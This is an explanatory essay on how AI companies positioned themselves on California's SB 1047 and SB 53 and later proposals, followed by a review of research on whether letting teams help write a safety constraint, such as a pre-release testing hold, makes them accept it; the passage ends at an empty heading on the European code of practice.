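Meta and Anthropic both worried about unclear duties. Meta could not tell what standard it would have to meet, and Anthropic thought the standards did not exist yet. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because each company writes its own framework. Anthropic came to support SB 53, but Meta, OpenAI and Google did not register positions on it under their own names. Their silence is weak evidence of their views, because a trade association can oppose a bill on behalf of members who would rather not do so publicly.

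The companies disagreed about liability, and no amendment could have satisfied both the Chamber's coalition and Anthropic. The coalition said SB 1047 would hold developers responsible for harm from models that other people built on top of theirs. Anthropic wanted developers to share that responsibility if their own safety protocol had contributed to a catastrophe. It argued that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from misusing its product, but a developer can train a model to refuse.

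SB 53 left out this kind of liability and capped fines at $1 million per violation. The Chamber, which had asked for a veto of SB 1047, took the milder position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. It thanked the legislature for its changes, but called the $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. For a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

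Meta's best argument against the bill was the danger to open models. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify, so its developer cannot control what happens to it afterwards. Kevin McKinley, a policy manager at Meta, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company was "aligned" with Wiener's goals but feared for open-source innovation. Meta had a commercial interest in saying so, but Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, raised the same concern on behalf of researchers and small businesses. Committee staff answered part of this concern by noting that developers would need a shutdown switch only for models they controlled. That left open who pays when someone else modifies a model and causes harm. The public record does not show that Meta dropped its opposition after the August amendments.

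The last objection was cost. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, warned that the amended bill would impose "burdensome compliance costs." Anthropic, which would have had to pay them, called the burden feasible for companies like itself. It had already applied its scaling policy to two product launches and found the work reasonable for any company that could afford a $100 million model. Compliance may have been cheaper for Anthropic than for others because it already had the procedures in place. Still, Anthropic's view of the cost is better evidence than NetChoice's because, of the two, only Anthropic had done similar work.

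KQED reported that prominent people in the industry, including many who had earlier raised safety concerns, were dismissing such concerns as science fiction while they fought the bill. Solution aversion could explain this, but people who want to defeat a bill also have a tactical reason to play down the problem it addresses.

### What companies spend money on

Spending is useful evidence of a company's position because the company gives something up to advance it. But US federal lobbying reports, which list the bills lobbyists worked on and the total spent, omit how much went to each bill and whether the client supported or opposed it. A company that reported spending $1 million could have been trying to strengthen a safety bill or to defeat it.

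Campaign groups usually state their aims. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were backing Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict AI rules and has more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards.

Brockman gave his own money, so his support for the network is evidence about one of OpenAI's leaders, not about the company. That support is in tension with the limits on superintelligence that he and Altman proposed in November 2026. He may have changed his mind, or he may want federal limits but not state ones. Anthropic's gift cost more than a letter of support would, but it also gives the company influence over what the rules will contain.

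### The laws that companies proposed in 2026

California and other states mostly asked for transparency:

| Bill | Main duties | Penalties | What is known of developers' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Assess risks, hire an auditor, hold back models with unreasonable risks | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | OpenAI opposed it, Meta and Google criticised it, Anthropic leaned in favour, Musk was in favour |
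| SB 53, California, 2025 (law) | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Anthropic in favour |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed in 2025 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Anthropic in favour |

By June 2026 Anthropic had also backed SB 315, a transparency bill in Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That month Amodei wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he wanted a government agency to have the power to block unsafe models.

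His essay of 30 November, which also announced the delay to Anthropic's training, went further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess a model's risks when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
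2. A government agency or an approved outsider tests and audits models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the agency can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

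Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A company that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

In 2024 Anthropic opposed creating a state agency with vague powers, and it opposed most enforcement before harm occurs. Two years later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an agency that can halt training before any harm. The shift does fairly well on the test for an honest change of mind. Anthropic had written in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry knew more. Amodei also named the evidence that changed his view, chiefly the effect of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, on cybersecurity. He kept the company's earlier position on liability, which could cost it money.

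But the five principles each leave open the details that decided companies' positions on SB 1047, such as what counts as "unacceptable" risk and how an agency would measure capability. When a legislator fills in those details, Anthropic will either accept them or ask for changes, and readers can then compare its response with its November essay.

OpenAI has also moved towards binding rules. It published a federal framework in 2026 that would make the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main body for evaluating frontier models. In September it called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the framework's obligations, though they read like a list, form a sequence in which important duties, such as tests for severe risks, depend on prerequisites that OpenAI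 did not state. A law based on the framework might therefore sound strict but be unenforceable for years.

OpenAI's objection to SB 1047 would not apply to a federal bill with outside tests and fines. If OpenAI supported such a bill, that would be good evidence that it meant what it wrote in 2024. If it opposed the bill for new reasons, its 2024 objection would look like an excuse, unless the new reasons were sound.

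### Why a company may want a law for what it will not do alone

A developer may support a law because it is willing to wait only if its rivals must wait too, since it would lose customers by waiting alone. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic warned that without the law, developers would face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes to compete.

Opposition to a law reveals more than a refusal to act alone, because a company can't use the excuse "we would wait if our rivals did" when a bill binds those rivals too. It can still argue that the bill misses some of them. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 might drive developers out of California, and no US law can make a developer in China wait. But moving its headquarters doesn't exempt a company from a state law written to cover every company that sells its model in the state.

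A supporter of a law may want something besides safety, because a rule that binds everyone can hurt some companies much more than others.

### The charge that such rules protect large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to serve itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

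Others had said much the same about SB 1047. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Fei-Fei Li, an AI scientist at Stanford whose institute receives money from companies such as Google, thought the bill "might protect the Big Tech". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, responded to Amodei's November essay by arguing that regulation made for companies with "armies of lawyers" lets incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also asked who would control the officials with the power to switch a model off.

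The charge has a sound economic basis. Many compliance costs are roughly the same for large and small companies. If a law costs $10 million a year to follow, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold spares them the cost, but also gives them a reason to stay below it. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds free them from the burden. For example, a start-up that builds on a large developer's model may have to meet conditions that the developer passes on.

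But some of the largest incumbents, including Google and Meta, fought SB 1047, which would be odd if the bill protected them. Perhaps it would have protected only companies that keep their models closed, but that would explain Meta's opposition better than Google's.

The commercial motive may be stronger now. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, an article in Tom's Hardware, cites a September 2026 Mozilla report that put open models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of the cheaper open models are Chinese. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, called the timing of the requests for a slowdown "very suspicious", though she believes the companies also worry about the risks. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the companies' views on safety are genuine but warns against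 letting them form a "safety cartel".

Examining each clause of a company's proposal is more useful than asking about the company's motive, which does not settle whether the proposal is good. A required 60-day wait before a new model helps to build its successor would most constrain the leading companies, including Anthropic. A ban on open models would remove competitors of closed developers without restricting the closed developers themselves. If a company backs only clauses like the ban, the charge of regulatory capture is probably right. Amodei's five principles mostly constrain the leading companies, but their effect on smaller rivals depends on the law's thresholds. In June Anthropic proposed to cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A legislator worried about capture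 could ask Anthropic whether it would still support the law if smaller companies helped set those thresholds.

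## Whether taking part in a decision makes people accept it

So far the head of safety at the invented company has written the three-week hold herself and then dealt with the training team's objections. She could instead give the team a part in the decision. Participation is any arrangement that gives the people bound by a constraint a say in it, from a feedback form to a right to block the rule. It comes in several grades:

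| Grade | What the head of safety does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Tells the team why the company wants the hold, and answers questions | She does |
| Comment | Asks for the team's views, ideally before she has made up her mind | She does |
| Joint drafting | Writes the rule together with team members | Both shape the text, though executives may have to approve it |
| Veto | Gets the team's agreement before the rule takes effect | Either side can block it |

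Explaining a rule to a team gives them no say in it, so it isn't strictly participation. The table includes it because people who comment on a rule or help draft it usually also hear the reasons for it, so an experiment has to separate the effect of having a say from the effect of hearing the reasons.

In *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research*, Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017) describe a similar scale, from taking part, through co-influence and co-determination, to full control. They reserve "participation" for co-determination. They use "involvement" for cases where employees only suggest how to reach a goal that managers have already set, and they consider it a management tool. By their standard, a company has only involved the team if it lets them choose the testers but not discuss whether to have a hold.

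### What a say in the rule could change

Giving a team a say in the hold could affect three outcomes. Acceptance is whether team members think the hold is legitimate and are willing to live with it. Compliance is whether the testers get their three weeks. The result is whether fewer serious faults reach the public. These outcomes don't always occur together, as when a fixed launch date left too little time for the testing and when company B's testers looked only for offensive language. A team can also comply while resenting the wait.

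Participation might work in four ways, and each predicts something different:

| Mechanism | How it would work | What a study should find if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Better rules | The team knows things about its models that the head of safety does not | Teams that had no say also do better under the improved rule |
| Better understanding | The team learns what the hold is for | A good explanation works about as well as joint drafting |
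| Fair treatment | The team feels respected because someone listened | Being heard helps even if the rule stays the same |
| Commitment through choice | People feel bound by what they chose | People keep a rule they chose better than the same rule, equally well explained, that someone imposed |

The evidence comes from factories, laboratories, government agencies and hospitals, and none of it from teams that build AI models.

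### The pyjama factory

The most famous experiment on participation took place at the Harwood company's pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. Its owner, Alfred Marrow, was a student of the psychologist Kurt Lewin and invited Lewin's circle to do research there. When managers moved workers to unfamiliar tasks, output regularly fell and many workers left. In *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), Lester Coch, the factory's personnel manager, and John French, a former doctoral student of Lewin's, tested whether participation would help.

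Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, reconstruct an experiment that most likely took place in the summer of 1947. Managers changed the jobs of several groups of workers and set a new piece rate, the payment for each item a worker finishes. They called the control group into the office, told its members that competition made the change necessary, and let them ask questions. Another group heard more about the reasons and chose representatives, who helped design the new job and set the rate. In the full-participation groups, every member helped design the job.

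The output figures below come from learn2reinvent's *WHAT ONE PAJAMA FACTORY STORY CAN TEACH US ABOUT RESISTANCE TO CHANGE*, a summary on a business website:

| Group | Workers | Output after the change | Resignations in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 18 | Fell to about two-thirds of the old level and stayed there for 30 days | 3 |
| Representatives | 13 | Dipped, then recovered quickly | 0 |
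| Full participation | 8 and 7 | Dipped for a day, then rose to about 14% above the old level | 0 |

The control group also filed grievances about the new piece rate and was hostile to the supervisor. The company checked the rate and found it slightly generous.

The managers broke up the control group after 32 days and scattered its members around the factory. Two and a half months later, they brought 13 of them back together for another pressing job of similar difficulty. This time everyone participated fully, and the group quickly reached the output that managers wanted. Burnes (2015), in *Understanding Resistance to Change*, highlights Coch and French's conclusion that resistance comes from the context of a change and not from the individual. The retest is the best support for that conclusion, because the workers who had resisted one change went along with the next.

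Resignations and grievances indicate whether workers accepted the change, while output measures a result. Compliance was hardly in question, since the old job no longer existed. The output differences are large, but the resignations are weak evidence by themselves. If the three workers who left had been a random draw from the 46, all three would have come from the control group about 5% of the time. Workers who sit together may also leave together, which makes such a cluster less surprising.

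### What else differed between the groups

Bartlem and Locke (1981), in *The Coch and French Study*, argued that the groups differed in the explanation they were given, their training and the amount of work available, as well as in participation. Any of these could have affected output. Well-trained workers recover their speed sooner, and workers who run short of material produce less than they could.

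The difference in explanation is the easiest to see. Managers told the control group about competitive pressure in general terms, but they showed the participating groups two garments and said the one made in 1946 had sold for twice as much as the one made in 1947. A worker who has seen this comparison has a stronger reason to accept cost cutting, whether or not she helps design the job.

The comparison may also have been misleading. According to Desmond and Wilson, US consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947, and a union official would have found no general fall in prices. The price of this garment could still have halved, but the workers had no independent way to check. If the garment was not typical, their acceptance rested partly on a selective account of the facts, and they might have withdrawn it once they learned more.

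The control group was also an unusual choice. Its members were hand pressers, and Lewin had described the factory's pressers as a close group that held output at 50 units and turned against a member who produced more. After the group broke up, that member's output rose to 92. Pressers who were already limiting their output might have resisted a new piece rate more than the other groups did, no matter how managers introduced it.

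An earlier experiment at the factory is another reason for caution. Alex Bavelas, also a student of Lewin's, let groups of workers decide their own output, and Lewin reported a substantial and permanent increase. When French tried to repeat the experiment, he at first got very different results. He blamed his own lack of skill as a democratic leader and wrote that the results improved as he learned. He may be right, but a company can't easily rely on an effect that depends on the skill of the person running the meeting.

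Even under "full participation", workers only helped draft the plan for carrying out the change and could not veto the change itself. Managers had already decided that costs would fall and productivity would rise, and the workers got no extra pay for it.

The workers had recently chosen a stronger form of participation by voting in 1946 to join the International Ladies Garment Workers Union, which gained the right to negotiate piece rates for them. William Gomberg, a senior union official, later wrote that the union did not know about the experiment and that tensions in the factory led to a stoppage. Marrow replied that the stoppage was a dispute within the union, and he thought someone had probably told the union about the experiment. Desmond and Wilson do not try to settle who was right. On either account, managers changed the piece rate in direct talks with workers who had just chosen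 a union to negotiate it. The published paper mentions the union only once.

### A repetition in Norway and a review

*An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory* (French, Israel and Ås, 1960) tested participation again, in a shoe factory. This time the union knew about the experiment, and Gomberg did not object. Groups that participated produced no more than groups that did not. Participation seemed to improve workers' attitudes mainly when they thought it was legitimate for them to have that kind of say.

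French and his co-authors suggested that the decisions the workers took part in had little effect on output. That explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the result. If it is correct, letting people help decide minor details probably won't change much. An AI company that lets its team name the testing programme but not discuss when testing happens would be making the same mistake.

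Wagner (1994), in *Participation's Effects on Performance and Satisfaction*, reconsidered the evidence from many studies. On average, participation went with better performance and higher satisfaction, but the effects were so small that Wagner questioned their practical importance. For example, if participation and performance had a correlation of 0.2, participation would account for 4% of the variation in performance.

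Part of the enthusiasm for participation probably came from how researchers measured it. If a worker reports both how much say she has and how satisfied she is on the same questionnaire, a good mood can raise both answers. Wagner and Gooding found in 1987 that such studies produced much larger correlations than studies that took the two measurements from different sources.

Wagner's review makes a 14% jump in output look exceptional. It does not prove that helping to set a safety rule would achieve little, because an average can hide large effects in particular conditions.

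### The rivals who designed their experiments together

Research on work goals better tests whether having a say adds anything to a good explanation. In *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance*, Latham, Steele and Saari compared people who helped set their goals with people who were assigned them. People assigned hard goals outperformed people who had helped set easier ones. When the goals were equally hard, participation made no difference to performance.

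Participation can therefore change performance by changing the goal. If employees who have a say set themselves harder targets, output rises, but an equally hard target set by their boss would have had the same effect. Participation can also make the goal easier. A training team that helps to draft the hold may bargain it down from three weeks to one, and its perfect compliance with the one-week hold would then be little evidence that participation had made it more willing to wait.

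Miriam Erez, another psychologist, had found that participation increased people's commitment to goals and their performance, whereas Gary Latham had repeatedly found that it did not. The two studied each other's experiments and agreed to run new ones to settle the dispute, with Edwin Locke as mediator, according to *It was science at its best*, an account by SIOP, a professional society of work psychologists. Locke was also one of the two critics of the pyjama factory study.

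Latham, Erez and Locke (1988) reported four experiments in *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*. They traced the conflict between Latham's and Erez's earlier findings largely to how each had treated people who were assigned goals. Erez's experimenters had stated the goal curtly ("tell"), while Latham's had given a reason for it and expressed confidence that people could reach it ("tell and sell").

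Both sides could have been right. Suppose people complete 6 tasks when an experimenter states a goal curtly, 8 when the experimenter also gives a reason, and 8 when they help set the goal. Erez would find a gain of 2 tasks by comparing participation with the curt version, while Latham would find no gain by comparing it with the explained version.

The result suggests that participation improves performance more by helping people understand a goal than by committing them to one they chose. If choosing a goal made people more committed to it, those who took part should have clearly outperformed those who were assigned a goal and given a good explanation. Better understanding may also account for the results at the pyjama factory, where the participating groups got the better explanation.

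The experiments involved short tasks in which participants had little to lose by accepting the goal. A training team may lose customers or a bonus because of the hold, which makes it harder to persuade them with an explanation. The team may also doubt the explanation, which the students had little reason to do.

Greenberg (1990) studied the effect of explanations when people did lose something. A manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants. Managers at one plant explained the reasons in detail and expressed regret, while managers at the other made a brief, impersonal announcement. Greenberg had records for ten weeks each before, during and after the cut. Employee theft rose at both plants during the cut, but much less at the plant with the full explanation.

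Theft is behaviour, so this is evidence about compliance as well as about what people say. The managers who gave more detail also showed more regret, so we cannot separate the effects of information and courtesy. Local differences could also have contributed, because each kind of explanation was used at only one plant. Still, the workers had no say over the cut at either plant, so an explanation can apparently reduce the damage from an unwelcome decision without any participation.

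### Being heard after the decision

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how someone makes a decision, apart from its outcome. People usually rate a procedure as fairer if it lets them express their views. *WHEN WILL GRIEVANTS DESIRE VOICE?* (2000) calls this the "voice effect" and distinguishes two kinds of reasons for it. The instrumental reason is that speaking up may get people a better outcome, and the non-instrumental reason is that they value being heard for its own sake.

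Researchers can separate the effect of being heard from the effect of influencing a decision by letting people speak when it is too late to change it. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, did this with 179 students. An experimenter set each student a goal for a task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others only afterwards, and the rest had no chance to.

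The students who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure as fairest, which suggests that influence matters. But those who spoke afterwards, when they could no longer affect the goal, still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did. This suggests that being heard has some value even without influence. Relevant information about the task also made the procedure seem fairer, which is another point in favour of explanation.

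A company could misuse this finding. The head of safety could finalise the hold on Monday, ask for comments on Tuesday and gain some goodwill without changing the decision. But the students had no long relationship with the experimenter, whereas a training team would deal with the head of safety again at the next rule. If the team had learned that her consultations never changed anything, it might take the next one as an insult. A late consultation is more honest if she says that the decision stands and that the comments will go into a review after, say, two releases.

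Fair treatment may also improve people's opinion of the company more than their opinion of the rule. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, summarise earlier studies in which a fair outcome mattered more for people's satisfaction with a decision, while a fair procedure mattered more for their view of the institution that made it. After a fair consultation, the team might dislike the hold but still trust the head of safety. Asking them only whether they like the hold would not reveal that trust.

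Brockner and Wiesenfeld concluded that a fair procedure matters most when the outcome is bad for the people affected. This is encouraging for safety limits, which are usually bad for the team in the short run. But the benefit may depend on how much control people get and how things turn out. *The effects of participation and feedback favorability on perceptions of fairness*, a thesis, compared four levels of control in groups of five people who solved problems together. Methods that gave people control over the decision tended to make the procedure seem fairer when the groups heard that they had done well. Hearing how well you solved a problem is different from having a launch delayed, so the thesis doesn't contradict Brockner and Wiesenfeld, but it is a reason not to expect the same benefit from every way of giving people a say.

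These studies measure how fair a procedure seems, not whether people then comply with the decision.

### Free choice and attitude change

The theory of cognitive dissonance offers an explanation for why people would become committed to what they choose. Leon Festinger introduced the term in the 1950s for the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. According to the theory, someone who freely acts against her own opinion can't blame anyone else, so she reduces the discomfort by changing the opinion. If she had to act that way, she has an excuse and feels less need to change it.

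In a 1983 experiment, students wrote essays in favour of banning alcohol on their campus. Those who wrote voluntarily changed their attitude to the ban more than those who felt forced. If the same effect applies to the hold, a team should come to believe in it after agreeing to it freely, but not after being ordered to comply.

A large new test did not show this difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes how 39 laboratories in 19 countries tested nearly 4,900 people. Most laboratories asked students to write in favour of higher tuition fees, which students generally oppose. Some students could decline, while others were simply told to write. A control group wrote about a neutral subject.

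Students who wrote an argument for higher fees became more favourable to them than the control group did. But those who were free to refuse to write it changed no more than those who had no choice.

David Vaidis and Willem Sleegers, who led the project, said the result calls this experimental method into question, but they did not declare the whole theory wrong. Writing an essay is also a much smaller commitment than drafting a rule over several weeks and then working under it for a year. Colleagues might hold a person to a rule she had publicly helped to write, and no essay experiment tests that pressure.

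Still, the head of safety should not assume that voting for the hold will make the team believe in it. The replication gives more support to having every member, including those who oppose the hold, write the best case for it. That might shift their attitudes a little, though nobody knows whether the shift would last until a launch. A free choice can still be worth offering because an order may provoke reactance.

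### Rules that companies help to write

US regulators have tried joint drafting on rules that impose costs. Normally a federal agency drafts a rule, publishes it and invites comments. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first forms a committee with representatives of those affected, such as companies, environmental groups and state governments, and tries to agree on a text with them. The committee usually decides by consensus, so any member can block its text. If the talks fail, the agency can still write the rule itself. Supporters expected negotiated rulemaking to save time and prevent lawsuits, because people would not sue over a rule they had agreed to.

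Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, tested both expectations in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) and found that negotiation neither saved appreciable time nor reduced lawsuits. Lawsuits challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules that the Environmental Protection Agency had completed, compared with roughly a quarter of the agency's rules overall.

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a one-in-four chance of being challenged, six or more would end up in court about 5% of the time. But the results are strong evidence against a large benefit. If negotiation cut each rule's chance to one in eight, six or more would be challenged only about 0.2% of the time.

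These calculations assume that the negotiated rules were otherwise like the rest, but agencies choose which rules to negotiate. Negotiation may have helped more than the figures suggest if agencies chose the most disputed rules, or less if they chose rules on which they expected agreement.

Coglianese also explained that negotiation can create new disputes. People can argue about who gets a seat at the table, what the consensus meant, and whether the final rule matches it. A group that was left out has made no promise and can still sue. At the AI company, a hold that the head of safety drafts with the training team could likewise surprise the sales staff, who have promised customers a date and weren't consulted.

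Philip Harter, a lawyer who helped develop negotiated rulemaking, disputed these findings in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He argued that Coglianese had mismeasured how long some negotiations took and had counted minor challenges as serious ones. The second objection matters because a lawsuit over one clause is a smaller failure than an attempt to overturn the whole rule. Harter had a professional stake in negotiated rulemaking, but readers can assess his objection to how challenges were counted without relying on his motives.

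Langbein and Kerwin (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making*, interviewed participants in both kinds of process. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied and said they had learned more, but their rules attracted lawsuits about as often as conventional rules did. Negotiation may well raise acceptance among participants without changing the level of open conflict.

Lawsuits are only a rough measure of resistance, because a company can obey a rule it is challenging in court or ignore one it never challenges. Lawsuit counts also don't show whether the negotiated rules produced cleaner air or safer water. Finding out would require comparing pollution under negotiated rules with pollution under similar rules that the agency wrote alone.

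### Surgical checklists

Hospitals provide evidence on results. A surgical safety checklist requires the people in an operating room to stop before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves, and check aloud such things as the patient's identity, whether the patient has had antibiotics, and whether a sponge has been left inside. Like the three-week hold, it interrupts experts who want to get on with their work, though only for a few minutes.

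*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. At each hospital, a local team introduced the checklist and trained the staff. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied what happened when hospitals across the province adopted checklists after its government required them to report publicly on their use.

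| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Evidence of compliance | Staff carried out all six safety steps that the researchers tracked for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Hospitals reported nearly complete use of the checklist |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

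In the first study, deaths fell by almost half. The changes in Ontario were small and could easily have come from chance. The data there were compatible with anything from a 20% drop in the odds of death to a 3% increase, a range that includes a modest benefit but not one as large as in the first study.

It would be easy to conclude that checklists work when staff help to introduce them and fail when a government orders them. Neither study tested this, because neither measured how much say the surgeons had. The studies also differed in other ways:

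- The patients in the eight hospitals were at much higher risk to begin with, and some of the hospitals were in poor countries, so there was more room for improvement.
- The eight hospitals had no comparison group. Other changes could have helped, and staff who knew that researchers were watching may have taken more care.
- Some Ontario hospitals may already have been following parts of the checklist before they officially adopted it, which would hide some of its effect.

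Compliance figures can mislead a regulator. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly complete use of the checklist but saw almost no improvement. In the eight hospitals, more than four patients in ten still did not get all six steps, yet far fewer patients died. A hospital can tick every box while the surgeon talks over the nurse reading the list, so compliance in Ontario could have been worse than reported. Or staff could have followed the checklist properly when there was little left for it to prevent. A regulator can't tell which from the reports, but an observer in the operating room could. Company B's perfect record of three-week tests raised the same problem.

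*Effective Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation* (Conley, Singer and colleagues, 2011) uses interviews at five hospitals in Washington State to examine how hospitals persuade staff to use a checklist seriously. Staff adopted the checklist where local leaders explained persuasively why it mattered and showed them how to use it, adapting their approach as they went. Where leaders did neither, staff became frustrated and eventually abandoned the checklist, even though the hospital required it.

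Five hospitals are a small sample, and people at the successful ones may remember the explanation as more persuasive than it was. But the finding agrees with the results from the experiments on work goals and from the pay cuts. It also suggests that people need to be shown how to make a change, as well as told why. A training team may understand why the company wants outside testing and still not know how to give the testers secure access to a model.

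## Writing a limit together with the team it binds

AI researchers have tried checklists too, and one group let practitioners help write its checklist. This is co-design, in which the people bound by a constraint help draft it.

### A fairness checklist

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They knew from aviation that people may not fully follow a checklist they didn't help write. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the pre-flight checklists, airlines seldom adapted them, and pilots skipped items that seemed redundant.

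The work took five steps:

1. The researchers held 14 interviews about how people found fairness problems and what they would want from a checklist.
2. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a first version from existing checklists and research. It covered six stages of work, from planning a system to maintaining it after launch.
3. In a first round of workshops, 19 people stuck notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items their team would find easy or hard.
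4. The researchers revised the checklist and showed it to 21 people in a second round, along with storyboards of how its use might go well or badly.
5. They revised it again and listed moments when teams already pause and could go through the items.

The practitioners helped shape a checklist that someone else had started, and the researchers made the final decisions about it. Many participants said it would be hard to consult the groups a system affects or to monitor fairness after launch, but the researchers kept both tasks in the checklist.

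The practitioners mostly wanted fairness work to become official. People who raised a problem without a formal process behind them risked a reputation as troublemakers, and one described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Another said that when time runs short, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". They also asked for examples of completed forms, support from their leaders and freedom to adapt the list to their own product. One participant had seen a similar change with accessibility, as teams had begun to delay launches over it.

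Their main fear was that teams would tick the boxes and stop thinking. One participant warned that if an item asked whether a team had met a certain number, "it becomes easy to game, without making things more fair". Another pointed out that product managers have incentives to look as if they have done the right thing. The researchers therefore left out numerical thresholds and used words such as "scrutinize" to prompt discussion.

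This makes the checklist harder to game but also weak as a constraint. Even under its strongest items, a team that cannot fix a problem only has to document why and "consider" aborting development or shutting the system down. A team could discuss every item sincerely and still launch on the planned date without breaking a rule. A head of safety who writes a testing rule faces the same trade-off. A rule such as "no release with more than two serious faults" invites arguments about what counts as serious, while "discuss the testers' findings" doesn't forbid anything. The rule could instead leave open what the testers look for but specify who tests, for how long, and who decides afterwards.

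The study does not show that co-design made anyone more willing to accept a limit. The two workshop rounds had 40 places and 38 different participants, so only two people can have attended both, and nearly everyone who saw the revised checklist was looking at changes other people had asked for. No employer had imposed the checklist, so nobody stood to lose a launch date by approving it. Recruitment through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts also probably attracted people who already cared about fairness.

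### Teams that adapted the checklist

In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) later asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to think aloud while adapting the same checklist to their own work. Three had used it before, but for the others the exercise was largely hypothetical. Each session lasted only about an hour.

Participants thought adapting the items was useful in itself. A team that goes through them together has to agree on what fairness means for its product and can refer back to that agreement later. One data science manager already did this in a meeting at the start of each project.

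Participants expected product managers to adapt the list, but almost nobody knew who would judge whether an item was complete or make the "go" or "no-go" decision. Several wanted an approver with more expertise, though most felt that their organisation had no such person. Others worried that an official approver would turn the checklist into "busywork". Both concerns are reasonable, because a team can easily ignore a checklist that nobody owns and has little reason to think about one that a compliance officer owns entirely.

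The freedom to adapt also makes evasion possible. One participant asked whether a team could skip stages that were not relevant to it. This is sensible if the team really has no use for a stage, but a team in a hurry could call any difficult stage irrelevant. The researchers ask how far a team can adapt such a resource before it no longer reflects what its designers intended. One participant said the checklist was for people who engage "in good faith" and did not know how to make a company do that.

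*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023), a study from Delft University of Technology, examined software rather than a checklist. It asked 30 practitioners to develop a machine learning model and analysed what they reported doing. Fairness toolkits, which offer ways to measure and reduce unfairness in a model, could both improve and harm their practice, and much depended on the person and the organisation. The study did not compare toolkits designed with users to toolkits designed without them, so it cannot show whether co-design prevents box-ticking.

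Most studies in the field lack that comparison. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only two used controlled experiments. Another 26 used workshops, with 12 participants on average. Workshops are a good way to learn what practitioners want and fear, but they cannot separate the effect of taking part from the effects of a better rule, a good explanation or enthusiastic volunteers.

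A company with 20 similar teams could run the missing experiment. It would pair the teams, let one team in each pair help draft a testing rule, and give the other the finished rule with a full explanation. Both teams would be bound by the same rule, so the company could compare how often each tested late or asked for an exception. Ten pairs would reveal only a large difference, and the rule might slightly better suit the teams that helped draft it, but the results would still be stronger evidence than another set of interviews.

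### The European code of practice

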